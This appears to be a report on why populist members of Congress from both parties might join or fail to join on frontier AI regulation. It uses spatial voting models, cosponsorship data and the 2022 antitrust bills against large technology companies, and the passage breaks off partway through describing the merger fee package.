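# Left-right populist coalitions in the US Congress and the regulation of frontier AI

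## The populist legislators and the kinds of rules at issue

A left-right populist coalition in the United States Congress is a group of populist legislators from both parties who back or oppose the same measure, whether or not their party leaders do. Such coalitions have appeared in fights over antitrust law, children's online safety and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The best-known figures are Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican. They disagree about most of what Congress does, but they attack the same technology companies and sometimes support the same bills.

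Their agreement matters for the regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers and company heads warn that such models could cause very large-scale harm. Congress had done little to restrain the industry by September 2026, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It is uncertain when populists of both parties can turn a shared hostility into law, and whether the rules they favor would make frontier AI less dangerous or would mainly change who pays for it and who profits. Almost all the evidence comes from the United States, where a bill can be blocked at an unusual number of stages, so it may not apply to parliamentary systems.

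### What makes a legislator a populist

Political scientists mostly use "populism" to mean a set of ideas. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser, in their short introduction *Populism* (2017), define it as a "thin-centered" ideology that divides society into two camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. It is thin-centered because, unlike socialism or liberalism, it lacks a worked-out view of how to organize an economy or a state. In practice it attaches to a fuller program of the left or the right, so two politicians can both be populists and want opposite tax policies.

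A populist legislator here means a lawmaker who presents politics as ordinary people against a self-serving elite that includes the heads of technology companies. The elite can be political, economic, cultural or all of these, but in the AI debate it is usually those executives. *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026), for example, quotes the phrase "a handful of Big Tech CEOs".

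Deciding which members count as populists takes judgment. Hardly anyone claims the label; Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser point out that people mostly apply it to others, usually as an insult. The definition also depends on a moral contrast. The University of Oslo's *Key definition* distinguishes populists, who divide society by virtue, from socialists, who divide it by economic position. Sanders calls himself a democratic socialist, and much of what he says about billionaires would count as a class argument by that test. Most observers still call him a populist because he combines economic and moral arguments.

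Populist talk also varies in degree with the audience. Gennaro, Lecce and Morelli (2024), in *Intertemporal evidence on the strategy of populism in the United States*, treat it as a strategy that candidates adopt when it benefits them. They found that Republican candidates for Congress used more of it in states where Donald Trump had more support, and that Democrats used more of it where Bernie Sanders did. A member who sounds populist in a campaign may therefore be responding to local voters, which tells us little about how that member will vote on a bill.

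*We (Not Them) The People*, a dissertation on populist rhetoric in Congress, applied automated word counts to more than 150,000 speeches from 2007 to 2021. Ideologically extreme members and members who used delaying tactics spoke in populist terms more often, and the most productive legislators did so less often. This correlation could run either way, since members whom the leadership shuts out may turn to populist speech because they cannot pass bills. The rhetoric itself may also do some damage. Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser argue that populism can force neglected subjects onto the agenda but also turns politics into a moral contest, which makes compromise very hard.

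### The legislators and what they object to

Eight people recur in the chapters that follow, seven of them current or recent members of Congress.

- Bernie Sanders fears that machines smarter than people could act outside human control. In September 2026 he proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence, roughly a system that exceeds human cognitive ability.
- Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is Sanders's partner on that bill. He also attacks companies that use personal data to set individual prices, and the money that the AI industry spends on elections, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*.
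- Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, has warned that investment in AI is a bubble and that the public should not bail out the investors.
- Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, has long objected to the market power of the largest technology companies. In December 2026 she was among the senators questioning the head of the chipmaker Nvidia amid concern that its technology had reached China, as Gooding (2026) described in *Thomas Massie and Donald Trump find common ground on Jensen Huang scandal*.
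- Josh Hawley talks about household electricity bills, lost jobs and children whom chatbots have harmed. He told Axios, in *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, that Republicans should stand "on the side of working people".
- Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who resigned from the House in January 2026, objected to a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.
- Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, distrusts government control of AI more than he distrusts AI. He lost his primary in May 2026 to a challenger whom Trump backed, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump-backed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie in GOP primary* (2026), and is leaving Congress.
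- Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's strategist, has no vote in Congress but a large audience on the right, and has appeared jointly with Sanders. He attacks the technology "broligarchs" around the president. In May 2026 he joined more than 60 Trump allies in a letter that called for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful systems before release.

Knowing that a politician is a populist is not enough to tell where they stand on AI. Massie said of AI in December 2026, "You can't ban math," and compared fears that it will wipe out humanity with earlier fears of the printing press. He thinks attempts to keep the technology from China are futile, and he suspects another motive behind them: "It's about keeping it from you." His populist view of the people against the elite thus leads him to oppose restrictions. Trump, whom Gennaro and colleagues count among the populist presidential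 candidates, has also rejected new limits on AI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he called efforts to restrain the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" and said that he himself was a sufficient guardrail.

Even the two who want the federal government to act disagree about who should hold the power. Casar wants Congress to write limits into law and fund regulators to enforce them. According to Straight Arrow News, Bannon would work through the president.

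Hawley's most frequent Democratic partner on technology, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, is not on the list. Blumenthal was a federal prosecutor and then his state's attorney general for twenty years, and he tends to argue, as a prosecutor would, that a company made a defective product or misled its customers and that the law should give the victims a remedy. He can be as harsh about the companies as Hawley is, but he does not usually present their conduct as part of a struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt ruling class, and commentators seldom call him a populist. A bill by Hawley and Blumenthal is therefore bipartisan, but it becomes a left-right populist measure only if populists on the Democratic side join it. If a bill passes with the votes of Blumenthal and the party leaderships, its success is little evidence of what Sanders and Hawley could do together.

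Many members of Congress legislate on AI without populism. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wants light federal regulation and no separate state rules. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted consumer protections for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

### Three classes of rule

The objections on that list range from human extinction to electricity bills, and a law that addresses one may do nothing about another. This section therefore groups them into three classes.

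A safety-relevant rule lowers the chance or severity of large-scale harm from frontier AI. The bill by Sanders and Casar, for example, would require developers to obtain federal approval before they deploy an advanced system. A distributional rule mainly changes who pays or who gains, for instance by stopping utilities from passing the cost of serving data centers on to households. A user-protection rule, such as Hawley's proposal to limit minors' access to chatbots, shields individual users of a product, often children.

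Three questions help sort a provision: which harm it reduces, for whom, and whether it binds the developers of frontier models. The last is especially important because a provision can address a grave danger without requiring anyone to act. In 2026, for example, Trump signed an executive order under which the leading AI companies can voluntarily let the government examine new models for cyber and national-security threats 30 days before release. The Dispatch called the order "a far cry from hard regulation". The table applies the three questions to that order and to four proposals.

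| Provision | Harm it reduces | For whom | Does it bind frontier developers? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal approval before deployment of advanced systems | Large-scale harm from a dangerous model | The public at large | Yes | Safety-relevant |
| Voluntary government review before release | Cyber and national-security threats | The public at large | No | Safety aim without a binding rule |
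| Limits on minors' access to chatbots | Self-harm and other injury to users | Children | Yes, if they run a chatbot | User-protection |
| Limits on passing data-center power costs to households | Higher electricity bills | Households | Only indirectly, through their power costs | Distributional |
| Ban on individual prices and wages set from personal data | Overcharging and underpayment | Shoppers and workers | Not as model developers | Distributional |

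Some provisions belong in two classes. Hawley would bar AI companies from training models on copyrighted works. This rule is distributional because it would benefit writers and artists, but it would also bind frontier developers directly and might slow them down. Hawley's concern for artists does not show whether slower training would make the models safer.

A provision's effect can also differ from its purpose. A requirement for federal approval is meant to improve safety, but it could help the largest companies against smaller rivals because they can best afford the lawyers and testing. An age limit on chatbots is meant to protect children, but enforcing it may require adults to prove their age. A charge on data centers could restrain the growth of computing power only if it were large enough to change what companies build. This report classifies provisions by the most direct effect of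 their text and treats sponsors' statements only as evidence of what the sponsors intended.

### How a bill becomes law, and where it stops

Any member of either chamber can introduce a bill, but most bills go no further. The chamber's presiding officer refers each bill to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing and a vote. The chair is therefore the first person who can block a bill, and can do so by taking no action, even if many members support it.

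The next step is the floor schedule, which the Speaker controls in the House and the majority leader controls in the Senate. House members can force a vote over the Speaker's objection with a discharge petition, but this takes 218 signatures, a majority of the full House, and members of the Speaker's party risk their leaders' anger by signing. In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a vote on a distributional measure, about who pays for data centers' power, while he opposed a moratorium on AI development. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reported that in the same week he said in television interviews that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) called the measure "relatively toothless" and the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the November elections.

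The Senate handles much of its business quickly by unanimous consent, but any senator can object. The majority then needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can block a bill that most of the chamber supports, as Mesa (2026) explained in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with spending and taxes, need only 51 votes, but strict rules limit what they can contain. A tax on data centers would fit those limits far more easily than a duty to test models.

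Both chambers must then pass identical text. Because so few bills survive this process on their own, members try to attach their proposals to must-pass bills, such as the annual defense authorization or the bills that fund the government. Opponents of regulation can use the same tactic. In May 2025 a House committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the budget reconciliation bill, as the Michigan Attorney General's office noted in *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025). The ban was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

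These stages favor coalitions that block bills over coalitions that enact them. Opponents need only agree that they dislike a bill, while supporters must agree on one text and carry it through every stage. Massie and Sanders could vote against the same bill, but it is hard to think of an AI bill that both would support.

The president acts last and can sign or veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026, as St. George (2026) reported in *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*, so the Speaker, the majority leader and the committee chairs will change in January 2027. The president will still be in office, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects that AI legislation will have to survive his veto. By Mesa's count, Senate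 Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate on an AI bill. If they all vote together, they will need four Republicans to reach 60 and eleven to override a veto with every senator voting. Hawley is the only Republican populist on the list above who will have a vote in that Senate.

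## When opposite ends of a legislature vote together: theory and statistics

Congressional procedure favors the opponents of a bill. A left-right populist coalition also faces the difficulty that two members who both dislike the present policy may want to change it in opposite directions. Political scientists analyze this with the spatial model of voting, which represents policies and legislators as points in a space and assumes that each legislator prefers the policy nearest to their own point.

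### Why a single left-right line rules it out

In the simplest spatial model of voting, policies lie on a single line. Each legislator has an ideal point, the policy he or she most prefers, and votes for the bill if it is closer to that point than the status quo is. For example, a legislature might have five members at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with the status quo at 1 and a bill at 0. The midpoint between the bill and the status quo is 0.5, so the three members to its left vote yes and the two to its right vote no.

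Different bills can have different midpoints, but each bill has only one, and it divides the line in two. The members at −2 and 2 can therefore vote together only if everyone between them votes with them. This allows a lopsided result such as the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but not an ends-against-the-middle vote, in which members at both extremes oppose those between them.

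Adding random error does not help. In the standard statistical version, which Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025) set out in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, a member with ideal point θ gets a utility of −(θ − b)² from a bill at b and −(θ − q)² from a status quo at q, plus a random term for whatever the model leaves out. The member votes yes if the bill gives more utility. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

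2(b − q)θ + q² − b²

The θ² terms cancel, so the bill's advantage is a straight-line function of the member's position. If the bill lies to the left of the status quo, the probability of a yes vote falls steadily from left to right, so it cannot be high in the middle and low at both ends. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, note that the same holds for any concave utility, meaning roughly that each further step away from the ideal point lowers utility by at least as much as the last.

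Researchers also use the model in reverse, to infer members' ideal points from thousands of recorded votes. A left-wing member who votes no alongside the right then looks like a moderate. NOMINATE, the best-known method of this kind, ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of Democrats in the 2019–2020 House.

### Bills that are too far from both ends

One repair is to use an unfolding model, in which a member votes yes only if the bill is close enough to his or her own position. Suppose each of the five members tolerates a distance of up to 1.2.

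| Member's position | Distance to a bill at 0 | Vote | Distance to a bill at 1 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | No | 3 | No |
| −1 | 1 | Yes | 2 | No |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | No | 1 | Yes |

The bill at 0 passes by three votes to two, with both ends opposed. If the members accepted only distances below 1, the same bill would lose by four to one. The bill at 1 splits the members between left and right as usual, so only bills near the middle make the two ends vote together.

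If a bill is at 0 on the ideological line and the line is folded there, −2 lands on 2. Votes show only how far a legislator is from the bill, so the statistician has to "unfold" the line to work out which side each legislator is on, which gives unfolding models their name. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery illustrate the problem with a survey question about whether current enforcement of immigration law is satisfactory. A person who wants more deportations and a person who wants fewer will both answer no.

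This is a somewhat odd account of legislators, because a left-wing member who rejects a modest move to the left is stuck with a status quo that he or she likes even less. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023) addresses this by letting a no vote represent either the status quo or a more extreme policy on the far side of the bill. Members choose whichever of the three positions is nearest to their own.

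*Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2024) presents a later version of the model. The probability of a yes vote is exp(−(θ − b)²), where θ is the member's position and b is the bill's, divided by the sum of the same expression for the bill and the two alternatives. With the bill at 0 and the alternatives at −2 and 2, a member at 0 votes yes with a probability of about 96%, a member at 1 with 50%, and a member at 2 with about 2%. As one alternative moves toward infinity, the formula reduces to the standard model.

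The more extreme policy is not up for a vote, so a member who votes no because they prefer it must either think that defeating the bill brings it closer or want voters to see their objection. In November 2021 the six members of "the Squad", a group of left-wing House Democrats that includes Ocasio-Cortez, voted with conservative Republicans against a bipartisan infrastructure bill. Seo and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to keep leverage for a larger package of social and climate spending. If that is right, a promise on the larger package could have won the Squad's votes. The same promise would have hardened the opposition of the conservative Republicans, who wanted less spending.

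Lei and Rodriguez's example is the January 2019 vote on the House rules, just after Democrats took the majority. Three Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez and the California progressive Ro Khanna, joined Republicans in voting against the package. They objected to a rule that required Congress to offset the cost of new spending, while Republicans opposed the package as the minority party normally does. The two ends were very unequal in size, with three Democrats at one and a whole party at the other. The March 2024 House vote on the TikTok bill, when Ocasio-Cortez, Thomas Massie and Marjorie Taylor Greene all voted no, is closer to the pattern in the table.

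### What the roll-call records show

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery fitted an unfolding model to survey answers, Supreme Court votes and roll calls from the 2019–2020 Congress. It described the data better than the standard methods did and placed people more consistently with what observers knew of them. The model's extra flexibility alone is unlikely to explain this improvement, because it has only one more parameter per vote and gave almost the same positions as the standard methods in simulated data without ends-against-the-middle votes.

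Lei and Rodriguez's 2023 study covered every House from 1987 to 2022, a much longer period. They dropped unanimous votes and members who had missed more than 40% of votes, and compared models by a criterion that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. Their unfolding model scored better than the standard one in every House. It also scored better than Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's version in 14 of the 18 Houses, and the difference in the other four was very small.

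These results establish that joint opposition from the extremes is common enough to affect the statistics, but it is not how the House normally votes. When Lei and Rodriguez applied their 2024 version to four Houses between 1993 and 2020, most members ranked about where they do in the standard ranking, and the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.96 and 0.99.

It is also unclear whether the unusual votes reflect a stable way of voting or occasional departures from the usual one. The 2024 version, which allows for large one-off shocks to a member's preferences, fitted the data better than the 2023 version, mostly because of a small number of centrists and extremists. Lei and Rodriguez infer from this that shocks may explain some ends-against-the-middle votes.

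Seo and colleagues account for departures from the standard model by adding a correction term for every combination of member and bill. They penalize every nonzero correction, so the estimate treats most votes as sincere and a few as protests. On a scale from 0 for the most liberal member to 1 for the most conservative, the correction moved Ocasio-Cortez from 0.475 to 0.032 in the House of 2019–2020. It moved Massie from 0.755 to 0.989 and Matt Gaetz, a hard-line Florida Republican, from 0.696 to 0.926.

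The corrected positions are much more believable, but Seo and colleagues judge success partly by believability, since they compare the results with the members' public positions. The finding that populists at both ends rebel against their parties also doesn't show that they rebel on the same bills. Massie and Ocasio-Cortez could each cast dozens of protest votes without ever being in the same coalition.

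### Distrust of corporate power as a second dimension

An unfolding model explains how the two ends of a legislature come to reject the same bill. For both ends to support a new law that the middle opposes, they must share a goal that the middle does not. The spatial model can represent this with a second dimension. For bills about technology companies, that dimension could plausibly be distrust of concentrated corporate power.

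Let the first coordinate be the usual left-right position and the second the strength of this distrust. A left populist is at (−2, 1.5), a right populist at (2, 1.5) and a centrist at (0, 0), which is also the status quo. Each votes for a bill if its straight-line distance from their own position is less than the status quo's.

| Member | Distance to status quo (0, 0) | Distance to a bill at (0, 1) | Distance to a bill at (−1, 1) |
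|---|---|---|---|
| Left populist (−2, 1.5) | 2.50 | 2.06 | 1.12 |
| Right populist (2, 1.5) | 2.50 | 2.06 | 3.04 |
| Centrist (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

A bill at (0, 1) restrains the companies without moving policy to the left or right. Both populists vote for it and the centrist votes against it. Now suppose its left-wing sponsor adds a large new federal agency, which moves the bill to (−1, 1). The left populist likes this version better, but the right populist would now prefer no bill.

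The right populist supports a bill at (x, 1) as long as (2 − x)² + 0.5² < 2.5², which means x must be greater than 2 − √6, or about −0.45. By symmetry, the left populist leaves once the bill moves more than 0.45 to the right. Making the bill tougher on the companies adds very little room. Even at a height of 1.5, exactly what both populists want, the limit is only 0.5.

These limits are narrow compared with the four units between the two populists. Each accepts the bills inside a circle of radius 2.5 around their position, and the two circles overlap in only about a tenth of the area of either. The limits also depend on how much weight the populists give to distrust of corporations. If it counted for a quarter as much in the squared distance, the widest limit would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.14. A politician can denounce technology executives every day and still give the subject little weight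 when a bill also creates an agency or a tax.

So the disagreement between Greg Casar and Steve Bannon over who should hold the power to regulate AI is more serious than it looks, because they could agree entirely on the second coordinate and still have no bill that both would support. The model suggests that such a coalition will do best with rules that need little new government administration. Both sides might accept a right for injured people to sue, even if they would not both accept a licensing agency with the same purpose.

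The two populists can agree on a no vote far more easily, since both reject every bill outside both circles. A bill at (0, −1), which removes an existing restraint on the companies, is 3.20 from each of them, and they vote against it for the same reason. They can also reject a bill for opposite reasons, as in the unfolding model. A joint no vote is therefore weak evidence that the two could write a law together, unless the bill's content and their stated reasons point to a shared objection.

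The number of votes needed widens the difference between passing a bill and blocking one. The two populists are a majority in a legislature of three, but in Congress they would need many votes from members content with the status quo to pass a bill. A few members can be enough to block one if the margin is close. In May 2021 the House passed a bill to fund security at the Capitol by 213 votes to 212. All Republicans and three Squad members voted no, and three others voted "present". If one of the members who voted "present" had voted no, the bill would have failed on a tie.

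The model thus predicts that populists of both parties will join to stop bills more often than to enact them. This is hard to test on roll calls alone because, as Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026) point out in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, members can vote only on what reaches the floor, whereas their campaign platforms can cover almost any issue. If committee chairs and party leaders keep the bills that populists jointly support from reaching a vote, the record will contain few joint yes votes however much the populists agree.

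The two repairs are also hard to distinguish using roll calls. When Seo and colleagues added a second dimension to their estimates for 2019–2022, it accounted for some of the protest voting, and the corrections to members' left-right positions shrank. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery deny that their unfolding model merely picks up a hidden second dimension. Each explanation could be true of different votes. Votes alone don't identify what a second dimension measures. The worked example assumes that it measures distrust of corporations, but none of these studies tests that.

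Evidence from outside the chamber might help, but Meisels and colleagues report that estimates of ideology from votes, donations and campaign texts agree only weakly within each party, though they agree very well on who is a Democrat and who is a Republican. Researchers therefore have the least reliable measurements of the distances that matter most here, those between populist and mainstream members of the same party.

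### Cosponsorship since 1973

Members can add their names to a colleague's bill without waiting for the leadership to schedule anything, so cosponsorship records some agreements that never reach a vote. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026) assembled these records for the House and Senate from 1973 to 2025 and treated each bill's sponsor and cosponsors as one group.

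Each bill's score compares its number of Democratic cosponsors with the number expected from a random draw from the chamber. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means random mixing and a positive score means more Democrats than chance would produce. In the House, the average score depends strongly on the size of the group.

| Members on the bill, including the sponsor | Democratic sponsor | Republican sponsor |
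|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 5–7 | +0.47 | −0.43 |
| 13–22 | +0.72 | −0.50 |
| 41–72 | +0.84 | −0.47 |
| 239–433 | +0.48 | −0.25 |

Party matters least in the smallest groups. This is partly arithmetic, because a bill with one to three cosponsors cannot score much beyond 0.6 or 0.7 in either direction, but the actual averages are far below that limit. The Senate has the same pattern. The largest groups are more mixed than the mid-sized ones, partly because a group that covers most of the chamber has to include both parties.

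Pereira and colleagues also tracked the simple share of cosponsors from the opposite party over time. Small groups kept a comparatively high share throughout the five decades, even as floor voting polarized. The share fell mainly in groups of intermediate size. A bill announced by two senators from opposite parties is thus fairly ordinary, but it is unusual, and increasingly so, for such a bill to collect a few dozen supporters and still be bipartisan.

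To study how a bill's group of supporters grows, Pereira and colleagues compared each House member who joined an existing bill with up to ten randomly chosen members who had not, covering about 1.46 million such occasions since 1981. Earlier work with the members already on the bill predicted joining better than earlier work with its sponsor. Members were even more likely to join if they had worked with two of the people already on it on the same earlier bill. This suggests that a left-right partnership on one technology bill could make the next one easier to assemble. But the study is observational, and shared committees or state delegations would produce much the same pattern.

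A bill's cosponsor count also depends on when it is introduced. Bills that end up with many cosponsors mostly date from the first months of a two-year Congress, and bills from the final months run out of time. Bernie Sanders and Casar unveiled their superintelligence ban in September 2026, less than four months before the Congress ended, so a short list of cosponsors would be weak evidence of how much support it could find in 2027.

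The main weakness of these data for studying left-right populism is that they classify members by party. A bill by two moderates from different parties and a bill by Sanders and Josh Hawley count equally as cross-party cooperation. Pereira and colleagues also found that members from the sponsor's state were especially likely to join, so some of the small bipartisan groups may be members who want the same thing for their state. The persistence of small bipartisan bills therefore doesn't show that populist ones have persisted.

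Cosponsorship also does not show whether a bill will pass. Bills with more cosponsors pass more often in both chambers, but Pereira and colleagues only describe this pattern and do not show that cosponsors cause it. A bill that is already popular will attract both cosponsors and votes. Many of the largest groups of cosponsors form around commemorative or symbolic measures. Signing on also takes little effort. In March 2023 Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, and five colleagues from the hard-right Freedom Caucus introduced more than 500 bills to cut spending, which raised the count of cosponsored bills without a comparable rise in the number likely to become law.

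Cosponsoring a bill also differs from voting for it, because a cosponsor endorses the text as it stands on the day of signing. In the worked example, if a committee later moves the bill from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) to satisfy other members, a right populist who signed the original has good reason to vote against the amended version.

### Who pays, who gains and which rules get support

The spatial model describes how far a bill can move before someone leaves the coalition, but it is less helpful in explaining which subjects a coalition will choose. Two older theories of regulation address that question in terms of who benefits from a rule and who bears its burden.

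The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), classified policies by whether people see the costs and benefits as concentrated on a few or spread over many. Those with a lot at stake organize, while those with little at stake usually leave organizing to others. The AI examples in the table apply Wilson's scheme.

| | Benefits concentrated on a few | Benefits spread over many |
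|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated on a few** | Interest-group politics: AI companies pay publishers and record labels for training data | Entrepreneurial politics: AI companies must test models before release |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: a federal law frees AI companies from state rules | Majoritarian politics: general taxes pay for public research on AI safety |

Wilson's term "entrepreneurial" refers to politicians or campaigners who mobilize an otherwise passive public, often after a scandal. The standard example is Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s. Populist legislators are well suited to that role because they usually describe a small group of executives harming many ordinary people. Client politics is an obvious target for them because it fits the same description.

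The scheme predicts that they will favor distributional rules over safety-relevant ones only if one emphasizes Wilson's word "perceive". A rule that keeps data centers' power costs off household bills belongs in the same cell as mandatory testing, since a few companies pay and a very large number of people gain. But a household sees its electricity bill every month, while nobody sees a disaster that testing prevented, so a politician who voted for the tests has little to show for it. On that reading, the theory predicts more support for rules on power costs, at least until an accident makes the danger of the models visible.

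The economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists" comes closer to predicting the content of a rule. In his example, Baptists supported laws closing liquor stores on Sundays on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable argument for them. Bootleggers had a financial reason to keep the laws in force, because their legal competitors had to shut. Yandle argued that lasting regulation tends to have both kinds of supporters, and that those with money at stake pay closer attention to the details.

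For an AI safety rule, the Baptists would be worried researchers, parents and churches. The most likely bootleggers are the largest AI companies, which could afford an approval process that smaller rivals could not. This is a problem for a left-right populist coalition, whose members united because they distrust those companies. If the companies support the bill, populists may suspect that it serves the companies' interests, but if they oppose it, the bill loses its best-funded potential ally.

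Publishers, musicians and household ratepayers can all gain from distributional rules at the AI companies' expense, and a populist can take their side without embarrassment. Yandle's theory, combined with distrust of corporate power, therefore predicts a leaning toward such rules. Payment for copyrighted training data is the clearest case, since the beneficiaries are already organized and know roughly what they would earn.

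Hawley's concern with electricity bills and copyright fits this prediction well, but the superintelligence ban and Bannon's support for mandatory testing do not. The House leadership chose to schedule the measure on data centers' power costs, so the theories look more useful for predicting which proposals will advance than what populists will ask for.

Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" account is difficult to test fairly. Almost any regulation has a moral advocate and somebody who profits, so a researcher who looks for a bootlegger after a law has passed will usually find one. A stricter test would name the organized beneficiaries of each bill beforehand and then track which bills advance. The superintelligence ban is a useful case for this test because it is hard to name a well-funded group that would profit from it within a few years. If Congress passed it in roughly its original form,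 that would be strong evidence against Yandle's account.

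## Antitrust bills against the large technology companies

Antitrust is the oldest cause uniting populists of both parties against the technology companies. The current effort began in June 2019, when the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, led by Rhode Island Democrat David Cicilline, opened an investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Its October 2020 staff report found that all four had abused monopoly power and proposed breakups as one remedy.

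The committee's Republicans did not sign the staff report. Ken Buck of Colorado agreed with much of its diagnosis but published a separate paper rejecting breakups. Jim Jordan of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, published his own paper about the censorship of conservatives. Bills followed the staff report, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes them, still calls the report their "intellectual foundation" in *The Case Against Outdated AICOA Bill Has Only Gotten Stronger* (2026).

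### What the two main bills would have required

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA). It targeted companies that run a marketplace and also compete in it, as Amazon does when it sells its own brands alongside other sellers' goods. Under the bill, such a company could not unfairly rank its own products above a rival's, use a seller's private sales data to compete with that seller, or enforce its terms of service in a discriminatory way that harmed competition. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), the 2022 version covered platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users, or 100,000 business users, and more than $550 billion in annual US sales or market value.

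The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would have enforced the bill. As Sykes (2022) explained in *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (S. 2992)*, a company could have defended itself on grounds of privacy, data security or the working of its platform. In some cases it could also have escaped liability by proving that competition had not suffered, whereas under ordinary antitrust law the government usually has to prove the harm.

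The Open App Markets Act was narrower. It would have required Apple and Google to allow other companies' app stores on their phones and to let developers use other payment systems, charge different prices elsewhere, and contact their customers directly (Washington Examiner, *Bill cracking down on Google and Apple app stores advances in Senate*, 2022). Its sponsors ranged from Cory Booker and Mazie Hirono on the left to Josh Hawley and Marco Rubio on the right.

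On January 20, 2022, the Senate Judiciary Committee, which then had eleven members from each party, approved AICOA by 16 votes to 6. Every Democrat voted for it, as did five Republicans: Grassley, Hawley, Ted Cruz, Lindsey Graham and John Kennedy. Two weeks later the committee approved the app store bill by 20 to 2, with Republicans John Cornyn of Texas and Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed. Early reports gave that vote as 21 to 1, but Tillis later had his vote changed, according to The Hill's *Senate panel advances bill targeting Apple, Google app store power*.

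Four Republicans opposed the first bill, AICOA, but supported the second: Mike Lee, Tom Cotton, Ben Sasse and Marsha Blackburn, who was a lead sponsor of the second. They evidently objected to AICOA's breadth, not to regulating Apple and Google as such.

### Why neither bill reached the Senate floor

The Senate never voted on either bill. Under the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA), the 2022 index to the Congressional Record lists a committee report and speeches on four days between May and July. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had suggested that he would hold a vote on AICOA by early summer, but in July he told donors that it lacked the 60 votes it needed. Supporters disputed his count, which can't be checked without a vote, and wanted every senator to go on record.

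The committee vote probably overstated support for AICOA. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, voted to advance the bill, although The Washington Times (2022) counted her among its opponents. CCIA (2022) maintained that most of the committee had raised serious concerns. CCIA was campaigning against the bill and chose which remarks to quote, but a senator who votes a bill out of committee while asking for changes has made little commitment to support it on the floor. Democrats held 50 seats, so even if all of them had voted yes, the bill needed ten Republican votes, and five Republicans had voted for it in committee.

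The companies also lobbied hard. The chief executives of Google and Apple contacted lawmakers themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Approves Antitrust Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2022). This surely made senators more hesitant, but sixteen of them still voted for the bill the same week. Lobbying can also succeed less visibly, by giving a majority leader reasons to spend floor time on something else.

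The remaining objections came from both parties. Some Republicans feared a larger role for federal agencies, and senators of both parties worried about cybersecurity if Apple and Google had to open their systems. The distinctively Democratic objection was about content moderation, a platform's decisions to remove or demote posts and apps. In June 2022 four Democratic senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Klobuchar to state in the text of AICOA that the bill would not restrict content moderation. They feared that a platform that removed an app for hate speech could be sued for discriminating against the app's owner.

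Some Republicans supported the bill for that reason. An explicit exemption for moderation might have reassured Schatz but lost votes on the right. The spatial model predicts this problem for an enacting coalition, although here the fatal amendment would have added a single sentence rather than created a new agency.

Brookings' *The Open App Markets bill moves out of the Senate Judiciary Committee* suggested that the app store bill's narrow focus might give it a better chance of passing. Despite that focus and a lopsided committee vote in its favor, the bill got no further than AICOA. It would still have imposed large costs on two of the richest companies in the world.

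### The package that became law

In September 2022 the House passed a more modest measure, the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act, by 242 votes to 184. The act combined three bills (Congressional Record, *Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2022*, 2022).

- The first changed the fees that companies pay when they notify the government of a planned merger. The lowest fee fell from $45,000 to $30,000. The fee for deals of $5 billion or more rose from $280,000 to $2.25 million, which is at most 0.045% of the price.
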